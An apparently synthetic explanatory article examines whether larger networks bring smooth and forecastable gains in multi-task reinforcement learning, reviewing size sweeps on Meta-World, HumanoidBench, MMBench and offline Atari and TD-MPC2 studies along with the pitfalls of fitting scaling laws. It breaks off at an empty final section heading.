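# Whether larger networks bring predictable gains in multi-task reinforcement learning

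## What a scaling law for a multi-task agent would claim

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a description of its surroundings (the state), picks an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Most work in the field trains one agent per task, while a multi-task agent learns several tasks at once with one set of network weights.

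Language models improve so regularly with size that developers can fit an equation, called a scaling law, to the results of small models and use it to estimate how well a large one will perform before training it. It is much less clear whether such an equation holds for multi-task agents, partly because people mean different things when they say an agent "scales".

### How one agent learns many tasks

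The return is the total reward in one episode, which is one attempt at a task from start to finish. During training, most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. Most agents in this literature have an actor and a critic. The actor, or policy, is the network that chooses actions. The critic, or value function, estimates the total discounted future reward for a given state and action. The actor learns to choose actions with high estimates, so a poor critic makes the actor worse too.

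Nobody hands the critic the right answers. It learns by temporal-difference learning, in which the critic's own later estimates serve as its targets. Suppose action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′. The target for the critic's estimate Q(s, a) is then

r + γ Q̄(s′, a′)

where a′ is the actor's choice in s′, and Q̄ is a copy of the critic that trails slowly behind the current one. With a reward of 2, γ at 0.99 and a later estimate of 100, the target is 101. If that 100 is too high by 10, the target is too high by 9.9, and training pulls the critic towards the mistake. Researchers call this bootstrapping. Many of these agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they draw batches, so that one step in the environment can serve many updates of the network.

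A multi-task agent needs one more input, a label for the task it faces. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) writes the policy as π(a | s, z), where z encodes the task, and sets the goal as the highest average return over all tasks. Multi-task studies typically score the agent on the same tasks it trained on. The simplest label for K tasks is a "one-hot" vector of K numbers, with a 1 for the current task and 0 for the rest. In *To Retain or to Adapt* (2026), which uses ten robot-arm tasks, the network takes in 39 numbers about the arm and the objects plus 10 for the label, and outputs 4 numbers that move the hand and work the gripper. Other agents get a written instruction, which in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) is supplied as a vector of 512 numbers. With either kind of label, one critic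 has to fit K different value functions with the same weights, which is one reason to expect that size might matter more here than on a single task.

### The task suites

Much of the evidence comes from three benchmark suites. One is Meta-World, which has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or inserting a peg. MT10 has 10 of these tasks and MT50 has all 50. The usual score is the success rate averaged over tasks, so a task that goes from never solved to always solved adds 0.10 to the score on MT10 and 0.02 on MT50.

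Scores from different versions of Meta-World are not comparable, so a scaling curve fitted on one version applies only to that version. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that the benchmark's reward functions had changed without documentation, and they reran several methods under both versions. One multi-task architecture, PaCo, solved 26.2% of MT10 with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new.

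*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has 27 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, 12 for locomotion and 15 for whole-body manipulation. With both hands attached, each of the robot's actions consists of 61 numbers, compared with 4 for the Meta-World arm. Multi-task studies use parts of the benchmark. For example, *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) uses one set of 9 locomotion tasks without hands and another of 20 tasks with hands.

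MMBench is the broadest of the three. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2026) assembles 200 control tasks across many domains and robot bodies, each with a language instruction and demonstrations. The tasks include arcade games and navigation, but 49 come from Meta-World, so Meta-World again makes up about a quarter of any unweighted average over MMBench. The bodies differ so much that some tasks need only one number per action, so *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), which extends the collection to 210 tasks, pads every action to 16 numbers.

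Returns on such different tasks need rescaling before anyone can average them. For HumanoidBench, *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) uses

normalised score = (return − random return) / (success return − random return)

so that 0 is the level of random actions and 1 is the level that counts as success. Nothing in the formula stops an agent from scoring above 1. A success rate, by contrast, has a hard ceiling there.

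### Higher, smoother, forecastable

The weakest reading of "larger networks help" is that the bigger network ends with a higher average score over many runs and tasks. Comparing two network sizes is enough to support this claim.

A stronger claim is that the score rises smoothly with size. Four networks, each four times the size of the last, might reach success rates of 0.50, 0.51, 0.70 and 0.71. Each larger network does better, but nearly all of the gain comes in one jump, which nobody would have predicted from the first two results. On a suite of ten tasks, such a jump could happen because two tasks suddenly become solvable.

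A stronger claim, and the one that makes a scaling law useful, is that results at small sizes can forecast the score at a size nobody has tried. To test this, a researcher fits the equation with some sizes left out, then compares the forecast with the actual scores at those sizes. A smooth curve can fail this test. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that, in the game Starpilot, a curve in mean return fitted the smaller runs well but extrapolated poorly. They argue that predictive power is the most important value of a scaling law, and that earlier work on reinforcement learning mostly did not test it.

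Papers on multi-task agents mix these readings. Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) describe the gains of their agent as "smooth and predictable", but they show a plot of scores at several sizes, without a fitted equation or a held-out size. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, ask whether more parameters "predictably" raise performance, and answer with learning curves and the remark that returns diminish. Both results are evidence on whether larger networks score higher and, to some degree, on whether the gains are smooth, but neither tests a forecast.

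### The saturating power law

A natural candidate for the equation is

S(N) = S_max − a N^(−b)

S(N) is the average score of an agent with N parameters, and S_max is the score the curve approaches as N grows without limit. The constant a sets how far below S_max small networks start, and the exponent b sets how fast the gap closes. Each doubling of N multiplies the remaining gap by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.25, a doubling removes about 16% of it.

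A success rate cannot exceed 1, so any steady gain per doubling in size must eventually shrink. If a success rate of 0.50 rose by 0.15 with every fourfold increase in size, it would reach 0.95 after three increases and 1.10 after four. The gain may shrink much earlier if some tasks stay unsolved at every size. The equation also gives a negative score when N is small enough, so it can only describe a limited range of sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats scaling laws for language models as local empirical models, not universal theorems.

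Three unknowns are hard to estimate from a few noisy scores. The two curves below use invented numbers, with size measured relative to the smallest network.

| Relative size | S_max = 1.00, a = 0.50, b = 0.25 | S_max = 0.85, a = 0.35, b = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Over the first three sizes, the curves differ by at most about 0.02, a gap that variation between training runs with different random seeds could easily hide. On one curve, a big enough network eventually solves everything, but the other levels off at 0.85. A study that stops at relative size 16 could fit either curve very well. Telling them apart would take a much larger held-out network or many more runs per size.

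### Counting parameters

N also needs a definition. McLean and colleagues use networks with three hidden layers and change only the width w, the number of units per layer. Two w × w blocks of weights connect the hidden layers, so there are about 2w² hidden weights. That is 320,000 at width 400 and roughly 33.6 million at width 4096, so making the layers about ten times as wide gives 105 times as many hidden weights.

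The input layer grows more slowly, in proportion to w. With the 49 inputs of an MT10 actor, it adds 19,600 weights at width 400, about 6% on top of the hidden weights, and well under 1% at width 4096. Counting it lowers the ratio from 105 to about 99. Counting other networks can change N much more. Many agents train two critics alongside the actor, which roughly triples N if all three have the same width, and some add an encoder or a world model (a network that predicts the next state and reward). A figure for N is therefore hard to interpret unless the author says which networks it covers. The exponent also depends on the axis, because N grows as w². An exponent of b in parameters becomes 2b in width, so the same data look twice as steep when plotted against width.

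### Fixed data or fixed compute

In a sweep at fixed data, every network trains on the same number of environment steps. The larger networks then require more computation, because each update passes through more weights. In an equal-compute comparison, every network uses the same total computation, so the larger ones train on less experience.

Researchers usually approximate the compute needed to train the transformer networks behind language models as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word pieces) in the training text. Zheng and colleagues use a similar formula for their game-playing agents, C = MD, where M is the computation spent on each observation and D is the number of observations. In both formulas, doubling N or M while holding C fixed halves D.

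That trade can be harsh on Meta-World. McLean and colleagues give each task two million steps. With the small network's compute budget and the same number of updates per step, a network with 105 times the weights would get about 19,000 steps per task. At 500 steps an episode, that is 38 attempts, fewer than the 50 goal positions in the test. The larger network would almost certainly perform worse than the small one, however well it does with the full two million steps.

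Scaling laws at fixed data and at fixed compute have different shapes. At fixed data, the score may climb towards a ceiling as the network grows, as in the saturating power law. At fixed compute, it typically rises and then falls, because beyond some size the budget leaves too little experience to train the network. Zheng and colleagues fit a parabola for each compute budget and take its peak as the best network size, which a fixed-data curve cannot show.

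The ceiling in a fixed-data sweep is also partly a matter of data. A common equation for the loss of a language model, its average error in predicting the next token, is

L(N, D) = E + A N^(−α) + B D^(−β)

where E is a floor that neither size nor data can remove. Hold D constant and the last term becomes a constant too, which no fit can tell apart from E. If agents behave similarly, S_max mixes what the tasks allow with what the experience budget allows, and longer training would raise it. Reinforcement learning adds a further setting, the number of network updates per step of experience. Two studies can match on N and on environment steps and still differ severalfold in compute because one of them reuses its replay buffer more.

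### Where the expectation came from

The hope for such laws comes from language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. By comparison, widths from 400 to 4096 on Meta-World span two orders of magnitude in parameter count. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each doubling lowers the loss by only a few percent, but people were impressed by how regular the improvement was.

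Kaplan and colleagues also concluded from their curves that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73. Ten times the compute should then go into a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times the data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that size and data should grow about equally, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) recounts that they trained over 400 models and estimated the best size in three ways, one of which was a set of sweeps at fixed compute. The disagreement is a warning that two teams with smooth curves can still give different advice about the next model to build.

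Reinforcement learning looked like a poor candidate for scaling laws. A language model trains on a fixed body of text, whereas an agent gathers its own data, which change as its behaviour changes. Bootstrapping also makes its training targets shift. Progress is also hard to measure, because designers often set rewards by hand and mean return need not vary smoothly even when learning does. Hilton, Tang and Schulman, in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), found power laws in model size and experience only after replacing return with a measure based on the compute needed to match an agent's performance.

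Experimental results were also discouraging. In *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 20 Atari games, one game at a time, with five runs per game. They scored the agents by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results to reduce the effect of outliers. When they made the next-to-last layer of Rainbow, a standard agent, eight times wider, its score fell by around 40%. They also tried replacing that layer with a "soft mixture of experts", in which the network blends the outputs of several parallel copies. Going from one copy to eight raised the score by about 20%.

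When the team shrank the eight experts until the agent had about as many parameters as the original, it performed just as well. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the architecture rather than the extra parameters.

None of this settles the multi-task case. The Atari experiments enlarged one layer of agents that each learned a single game. A network may not need the extra capacity to learn one game, but it could use it to learn fifty tasks. McLean and colleagues explored this possibility by varying the width of a network with no special architecture on MT10 and MT50.

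## Experiments that enlarge the whole agent during online training

The most direct test of whether larger networks help is a size sweep, in which researchers train the same agent at several sizes on the same tasks and compare the scores. The table lists four sweeps from online multi-task training. Three hold the number of environment steps fixed, while the sweep on 80 tasks counts the steps each network takes to reach a target score.

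| Study | What grows | Sizes | Tasks | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLean and colleagues | actor and critic | widths from 400 to 4096 | MT10 and MT50 | 2M per task |
| *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* | critic | about 1M to 1B parameters | 9 HumanoidBench tasks | 1M per task |
| *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* | critic | about 16M to 1B parameters | 80 tasks from two suites | until the target |
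| Hansen and colleagues | all networks, including the world model | 2M, 5M, 20M and 80M parameters | 200 MMBench tasks | 100M in total |

### A plain network against specialised ones

Newer architectures for multi-task learning score higher on Meta-World, but they also tend to have more parameters, so it was unclear whether their design or their size explained the higher scores. McLean and colleagues tested this with three of them. Soft Modularization routes each task through its own mixture of shared modules. PaCo builds the weights for each task by combining a shared set of parameters according to a task-specific vector. MOORE passes the state through several "expert" networks and combines their outputs with information about the task.

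The plain alternative is a network with three hidden layers and a separate output head for each task. It is trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards the actor for varied actions as well as high return. For each rival, the team widened the actor and critic together until their parameter count was as close as possible to the rival's without exceeding it. Over ten runs per configuration, the plain network matched or beat all three rivals on both MT10 and MT50. Widening it further improved performance somewhat, with diminishing gains.

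The comparison tests architectures rather than complete published methods. Soft Modularization normally adjusts the weight of each task's loss during training, and PaCo normally resets some parameters and masks out some losses to keep training stable. McLean and colleagues left out these extras and gave all the methods the same batch size and replay buffer. This is a sensible way to isolate the architecture, but a wide plain network could still perform worse than PaCo with its extras.

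They also checked their versions of the rival methods against the published scores. With the older reward functions restored, Soft Modularization reached 71.4% on MT10, against a published 71.8%. PaCo reached 73.6%, against 71.6% for its published version without the extras. MOORE reached 83.2% on MT10, against a published 88.7%, a gap of 5.5 points, or about half a task. The gap may come from a different limit on the randomness of the actions, or from testing on 50 episodes instead of 10. Either way, a plain network that beats 83.2% has not necessarily beaten MOORE at its best. On MT50, MOORE's two scores are much closer, at 72.0% and 72.9%.

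Returns have to diminish on MT10, because an agent that already solves 83.2% of it has less than two tasks left to gain. MT50 leaves more room, since an agent at 72.0% has the equivalent of 14 tasks still to solve. A flattening curve on MT50 is therefore more informative, but it has at least two possible explanations. The extra parameters may not help with the remaining tasks, or two million steps may be too little experience to learn them at any size. Longer runs at the largest width could distinguish between these explanations, but the study does not include any.

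Adding depth helped less than adding width. Networks with four hidden layers also outperformed the competing methods on MT10, but they did no better than networks with three. McLean and colleagues suspect that the learning signal fades as it travels back through a deeper plain network, and that depth would need skip connections, which let a layer's input bypass it. Their curve shows the effect of widening a three-layer network, and it would be risky to assume that parameter count has the same effect in networks of any shape. Widening also showed signs of trouble, since the widest network on MT10 had the highest share of dormant neurons even though it had the best success rates.

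### A plain network that gets worse

The sweep in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* also starts from soft actor-critic but includes much larger networks. Its agent, BRC, has a critic made of residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input, with layer normalisation to keep the activations in a steady range. The critic learns by classifying values into 101 bins instead of predicting a single number. A learned vector of 32 numbers identifies the task for the agent.

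Only the critic grows in this sweep. It keeps two blocks while its width doubles repeatedly from 256 to 8192 units. Each doubling roughly quadruples the parameter count, which rises from about 1 million to about 1 billion. The actor's default width is 256, so nearly all of a large BRC agent's parameters are in the critic.

The BRC paper compared four kinds of critic on the nine HumanoidBench locomotion tasks: a plain network, a normalised design called SimBa, and BRC's design with and without the classification loss. The plain critic got worse as it grew, whether the agent learned one task or all nine. The normalised critics improved steadily as they grew, and BRC's design with the classification loss did best.

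On Meta-World, by contrast, a plain network had improved all the way to a width of 4096. The two experiments differ in so many ways that it's hard to say why their results differ. The Meta-World experiment controls a robot arm with four action numbers, widens the actor and critic together, gives each task its own output head and allows two million steps per task. The HumanoidBench experiment controls a humanoid with 19 action numbers, widens only the critic and allows one million steps per task. Its sweep also continues far beyond the size of the widest Meta-World network, which has about 34 million hidden weights. Neither study sweeps its plain network on the other's tasks. It seems safe to conclude that training on many tasks does not by itself make extra parameters useful. If the wrong critic can make larger networks perform worse instead of better, then a scaling law for multi-task agents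 has to specify the critic, and probably much else about the training setup.

With BRC's critic, the number of tasks did seem to matter. Single-task performance saturated at around 64 million parameters, while the multi-task agent was still improving beyond 250 million. Presumably, an agent can use more capacity when it learns nine tasks than when it learns one.

However, the nine-task agent also trained on more data: a million steps on each task, or nine million in total, compared with one million for a single-task agent. The extra data alone could move the saturation point to a larger network. The number of updates is a less likely explanation. BRC makes two updates each time it takes a step in all its tasks in parallel, so the nine-task agent makes about as many updates as a single-task agent, though with batches four times as large. Training a single-task agent on nine million steps would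 show how much of the difference comes from having nine tasks.

### A straight line through four points

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* also contains the only fitted size curve among these sweeps. The experiment uses 80 tasks from Meta-World and DeepMind Control, a suite of simulated bodies such as walkers and swimmers. The researchers counted how many online steps BRC took to reach 50%, 75% and 100% of the final score of TD-MPC2, a world-model agent trained on recorded data from the same tasks, with six million transitions per task. They tested critics of about 16 million, 64 million, 256 million and 1 billion parameters, with five runs per size, except three for the largest.

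The billion-parameter agent was the fastest, reaching the full target with 64,000 transitions, almost 100 times fewer than TD-MPC2 had used. The researchers then fitted a straight line for each of the three targets by least squares in logarithmic space, and report that logarithmic curves describe the improvement well.

Counting the steps needed to reach a target score has an advantage over measuring success rates, because the number of steps can keep falling long after a success rate would have reached its ceiling. But the count doesn't measure performance after the agent reaches the target, so the fitted lines don't show whether a larger critic that reaches TD-MPC2's score sooner also ends up with a higher score.

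Four points are enough to support the claim that larger critics learned from fewer steps over a 64-fold range of sizes. The fitted slope gives a rough estimate of how many steps each fourfold increase in size saved.

They are much weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. A straight line has two constants, so only two points' worth of information is left to reveal a bad fit. The invented example below shows how little that can reveal. In the first column of results, each fourfold increase in size reduces the number of steps by 20%, which is a power law. The second column is a least-squares line fitted to the first four of those values against the logarithm of size.

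| Critic size | Steps under the power law | Steps on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 16M | 100 | 98 |
| 64M | 80 | 82 |
| 256M | 64 | 66 |
| 1B | 51 | 49 |
| 4B | 41 | 33 |
| 64B | 26 | 1 |

Both curves could be described as a "logarithmic curve" that models the results well. The line accounts for 99% of the variation in the four values it was fitted to, and the differences of about 2 are too small to detect with any realistic number of training runs. But at 4 billion parameters the two curves differ by a fifth, and at 64 billion one of them predicts that the agent will learn almost instantly.

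Even if the form of the curve is right, a forecast from four points is very uncertain. Fitting a line to four points leaves only two degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the forecast, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. Extrapolation widens it further. If the points scattered by about 10% around a straight line relating log steps to log size, the 95% interval for a critic four times larger than the largest one tested would run from about half the predicted number of steps to about double. Fitting separate lines for the 50%, 75% and 100% targets adds little certainty, because all three targets come from the same training runs.

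The paper's summary that sample efficiency "still improves past 1B parameters" is also slightly overstated. The largest critic has about a billion parameters, so the results show improvement only up to that size.

### MR.Q and Newt on MMBench

Obando-Ceron and colleagues call the gains of the MR.Q agent smooth and predictable. MR.Q has an actor and two critics that work on an encoded version of the state. Besides learning values, it learns to predict the next encoded state, the reward and whether the episode will end. It uses these predictions only to train the encoder, not to plan.

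The comparison agent is Newt, which Hansen and colleagues introduced with MMBench. Newt also learns to predict what happens next, but it uses those predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that MR.Q's score rose steadily with network size, while Newt gained less and was more sensitive to the choice of size. They average their results over five runs. The appendix has no fitted curve either, so "predictable" seems to mean that the plotted scores rise steadily as the network grows.

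Newt's size sweep produced results more favourable to scaling. Hansen and colleagues trained versions with 2, 5, 20 and 80 million parameters on all 200 tasks and saw "a clear benefit in scaling model and batch size", up to a point. They contrast this with the marginal gains earlier work found on single tasks.

Different training budgets may be one reason for the disagreement about Newt. Hansen and colleagues train for 100 million steps in total, or 500,000 per task. Obando-Ceron and colleagues use a main budget of 10 million steps, or 50,000 per task when an agent learns all 200. Newt is still at an early stage of training after 10 million steps. With 20 million parameters, its average score was 0.31 after 20 million steps and 0.44 after 100 million. Its planner is also biased at first towards the actions of a policy trained on demonstrations, and this bias fades out between 2 million and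 12 million steps. If the MR.Q comparison kept that schedule, a run of 10 million steps would end before the bias was gone.

The head-to-head results on all 200 tasks partly fit this explanation. After 2 million steps MR.Q scored 0.11 and Newt 0.08, but their final scores were similar. A larger Newt might also catch up given more steps. But Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran some comparisons for up to 50 million steps and MR.Q stayed ahead, so the step budget may not be the full explanation. A size sweep of both agents at 10 million and at 100 million steps would show whether it is.

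In Newt's sweep, going from 20 to 80 million parameters doubles the width of the layers, adds a fourth layer to the encoder, enlarges the encoded state from 512 numbers to 704, and raises the number of value networks from five to seven. A change in the score between these sizes could come from any of these differences. The value networks hold 55% of the parameters in the 20-million version. Newt computes its training targets from the lowest estimate in a random subset of them, so adding two more may alter the targets as well as the capacity.

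For a scaling law, it also matters why the gains level off. On MT10, a plateau could be the ceiling of the benchmark, but the 20-million-parameter version of Newt scores only 0.438 on a scale that ends at 1. Although a score of 1 is unattainable on some MMBench tasks, a collection of 200 single-task agents averaged 0.65 with the same 100 million steps shared among them, and 0.80 after a billion steps. Something other than the benchmark's ceiling must be limiting the larger versions of Newt.

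Hansen and colleagues conjecture that the best combination of network size and batch size depends on the number of tasks, and that more tasks will require proportionally larger networks and batches. If they are right, a sweep of network size at a fixed batch size could show a plateau that a larger batch would remove. An equation in N alone would then reflect the choice of batch size as much as the effect of network size. The number of updates per environment step could confound the results in the same way, since Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that MR.Q kept improving with more updates and that Newt benefited less.

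They also ran a smaller sweep with PPO, another widely used algorithm, on two single-task locomotion problems. Across four network sizes, ordinary PPO gained little or nothing from a larger network, and on one of the problems some larger networks did worse than smaller ones. Adding MR.Q's kind of predictive training raised the score at every size. As with BRC's critic, the training method determined how much a larger network helped. This is weaker evidence of scaling, though, because a method can raise the score at every size without making larger networks score higher than smaller ones.

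### A small agent with higher scores

In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that their agent EZ-M, which has 16 million parameters, beats BRC, which they describe as a billion-parameter model, on HumanoidBench. This is evidence against parameter count being the main thing that determines performance. EZ-M learns a world model and searches through it before acting, simulating 32 steps of a search tree for each decision.

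They trained EZ-M on nine tasks without hands and on 14 tasks with hands, using three runs and a limit of one million environment steps in each case. The averages below are calculated from their tables, which give each agent's return on every task and the random and success levels needed to normalise the scores. The capped averages count any score above 1 as 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for exceeding the success level.

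| Average normalised score | BRC | EZ-M |
|---|---|---|
| 9 tasks without hands | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 9 tasks without hands, capped | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 14 tasks with hands | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 14 tasks with hands, capped | 0.51 | 0.63 |

On the nine tasks without hands, the two agents are about equal, and the winner depends on how one treats scores above the success level. Liu and colleagues count EZ-M as solving or leading seven of the tasks, but BRC has the higher return on six, including some that both agents solve. EZ-M's clearest win is on the hurdle task, where its return is 542 and BRC's is 232.

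When the robot has hands, EZ-M has a higher return than BRC on 10 of the 14 tasks, and on running its return is 818 against BRC's 172. BRC does better mainly at sitting, where Liu and colleagues suspect that their world model struggles to predict the robot's contact with itself.

The billion-parameter label for BRC is doubtful. Its default critic is 4096 units wide, with about 256 million parameters, and *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* used a single default configuration for its benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues took baseline scores from earlier publications where they could and otherwise ran the official code. They do not state which size of BRC their scores come from, but neither the published scores nor the official code would normally involve the billion-parameter version. BRC was therefore probably about 16 times the size of the other agent, rather than more than 60 times. Even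 at that ratio, the result counts against the idea that the bigger agent should win.

The training conditions are a more serious problem for the 14 tasks with hands. BRC's original experiment had 20 such tasks and trained for two million steps on each, so the comparison stops halfway through BRC's usual training. If the BRC scores come from the halfway point of the original runs, that agent was also learning six other tasks. An agent that starts slowly and keeps improving would look worse at that point than at the end of its training. The nine tasks without hands don't have this mismatch, because both papers use the same tasks and the same million steps, and EZ-M's advantage mostly disappears on them.

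Parameter count is also a poor guide to how much computation each agent uses. EZ-M's search runs its networks many times for each decision, and EZ-M repeats the search on stored experience to produce better training targets. Liu and colleagues report that the nine-task suite took EZ-M about 10 hours on two graphics processors and BRC more than 40 hours on one of the same type. BRC therefore used roughly twice as much processor time, although it has perhaps 16 times as many parameters.

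This does not contradict the finding that BRC improves with size. Liu and colleagues did not vary the size of EZ-M, and a version with 64 million parameters might do better still. But their results do rule out a single curve that predicts any multi-task agent's score from its parameter count. The constants in the saturating power law, S_max, a and b, would have to be estimated separately for BRC and EZ-M, and probably again after any change to the critic, the batch size or the number of steps.

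Within a fixed recipe, there is good reason to expect a larger network to help over part of the size range. This is useful for choosing between two sizes that someone has already tried, but less so for deciding whether to train a network four times larger than any of them. The BRC researchers could have tested such a forecast by fitting their lines to the three smaller critics and comparing the prediction with the billion-parameter runs they already had. McLean and colleagues could have done the same with their widest network, and their ten runs per width would have shown how large an error to expect by chance. Newt's sweep is less suitable, because a saturating power law has three constants and would pass exactly through the scores at 2, 5 and 20 million parameters if they rose with shrinking gains. The 80-million-parameter version could then show that the prediction was wrong, but the fit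 would give no estimate of the forecast's likely error.

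## Models of several sizes trained on recorded experience

When networks of different sizes train online, they behave differently and so collect different experience. Each network's score therefore reflects both its size and its data. Offline training separates these effects by having every network learn from the same experience, which researchers record in advance, usually by training one agent per task. The networks don't interact with the environment until the final test.

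Training on recorded experience makes the effect of model size easier to isolate, but it leaves out exploration, because the recorded agents have already found whatever rewards appear in the data. The effect of size also depends on how good those agents were.

### Imitating actions and learning values

The simplest offline method is behavioural cloning, in which the network learns to predict the recorded action in each state. This is supervised learning with fixed right answers, like predicting the next word of a text. But the network copies bad actions as faithfully as good ones. A decision transformer reduces this problem by also learning which returns followed which actions. At test time, it picks actions that tend to be followed by a high return.

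Offline value learning keeps the critic and its bootstrapped targets. In principle it can do better than any recorded episode, by joining good stretches of several mediocre ones. But the target r + γ Q̄(s′, a′) may involve an action a′ that never occurs in the recordings. If the critic overrates that action, an online agent will eventually try it and find out, whereas an offline agent never will. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) therefore adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

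α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all possible actions a′, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest action value in the state, so training pushes down the value of whichever action looks best. The second term pushes the recorded action's value back up.

### Atari in 2022

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) compared decision transformers with conservative Q-learning (CQL) on 41 Atari games. Both trained on recordings of DQN agents, each of which had learned values for a single game. The recordings covered the agents' training from clumsy early attempts to expert play. Decision transformers with 10, 40 and 200 million parameters improved reliably with size, and the largest reached an interquartile mean of 126% of human performance. CQL did not improve as its critic grew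 from about 5 million to 120 million parameters.

Most of these scores come from a single training run, but Lee and colleagues trained the 40-million-parameter transformer with five random seeds. Its scores averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the gap between 95% and 126% is too large to be explained by the random seed.

They blamed CQL's failure on temporal-difference learning, which they thought became less stable in larger networks. Later that year, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) showed in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* that value learning could improve with size. They replaced the convolutional network with ResNets, image networks built from residual blocks, and normalised the network's features. The gain from size also depended on the loss function. Going from a 50-layer ResNet to a 101-layer one raised the median score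 across 40 games from 41% to 60% with a squared-error loss, but from 54% to 99% when the critic classified values into bins.

Kumar and colleagues call the relation between size and performance a power law, although they give no exponent and ran most models once. Their results also depended on the conservative penalty. Removing it cut the largest agent's interquartile mean from 114% to 14%, though in a smaller test on six games the score fell only from 223% to 188%.

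The same paper contains good evidence that data quality can determine whether size helps. A second dataset kept only the first fifth of each DQN agent's experience, in which play averaged 51% of human level. On this data, the paper's 80-million-parameter value learner reached 78%, while a 200-million-parameter decision transformer reached 31%. The paper's per-game scores show that this transformer did better than a 40-million-parameter one on 20 of the 40 games and worse on the other 20. On the full recordings, the same fivefold increase in size raised the decision transformer's score by about 30 points.

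Value learning has since worked at scale outside Atari. In *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024) trained models on a mix of expert and weaker behaviour from 132 control tasks. Their models beat behavioural cloning, and they report scaling laws similar to those of supervised learning.

### TD-MPC2 and a forecast from its published scores

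Hansen, Su and Wang ran the best-documented size sweep of this period in *TD-MPC2* (2023), before they introduced Newt. TD-MPC2 learns a world model and a value function together, then plans with them. The models were trained on 545 million transitions from the replay buffers of 240 single-task agents, covering all 50 Meta-World tasks and 30 from DeepMind Control. The parameter counts below include every network in the agent.

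| Parameters | Normalised score (0 to 100) | Gain per doubling since the previous size | GPU days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 16.0 | – | 3.7 |
| 5M | 49.5 | 14 | 4.2 |
| 19M | 57.1 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 48M | 68.0 | 8 | 12 |
| 317M | 70.6 | 1 | 33 |

Hansen and colleagues chose to "refrain from formulating a scaling law", but observed that the score seemed to rise linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, with no sign of saturation at 317 million parameters. Both remarks look optimistic given the third column, where the last doublings each added about one point.

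Their scores allow a rough test of forecasting. A straight line in log size, fitted by least squares to the four smaller models, predicts a score of 95 for the largest, which is 24 points too high. The saturating power law S_max − a N^(−b), fitted to the same four models, predicts 72, which is one point too high, and estimates the ceiling S_max at about 76.

This is encouraging, but some of the accuracy is probably luck. The fitted curve is off by as much as 3.6 points at the sizes used to fit it, so there was no reason to expect an error as small as one point at a size nearly seven times larger. Four scores are also too few for a useful estimate of the forecast's uncertainty. The comparison mainly shows how much the choice of equation matters, since two curves that both rise over the smaller sizes differ by 23 points at the next one.

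The ceiling of 76 would apply only to this method and this dataset. BRC later reached the large model's score online with almost 100 times fewer transitions. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its world-model agent clearly outperforms TD-MPC2 in multi-task offline training, and that its scores rise with each increase in model size from 1.7 million to 340 million parameters. This suggests that the flattening in the table comes at least partly from TD-MPC2 itself.

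In *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues took TD-MPC2 models trained on 70 of the 80 tasks and taught them the other ten online, using a million steps in total. To limit forgetting, they also trained each model to reproduce its original outputs on stored examples of the old tasks. After this training, the 5-million-parameter model averaged 45.1 over all 80 tasks and the 19-million-parameter model averaged 49.7, with three runs per size and standard deviations below 2 points.

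The larger model ended up with a higher average score, but it is unclear whether it adapted better to the new tasks. Seven eighths of that average comes from the old tasks, where the larger model presumably had a head start. In the original sweep, the same increase in size added 7.6 points. Shen and colleagues also matched each of the ten new tasks to a similar old one and measured performance before training on the new tasks. Both sizes scored about 10 out of 100. Separate final scores for the old and new tasks at each size would settle the question.

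### Plain transformers and experts on up to 160 tasks

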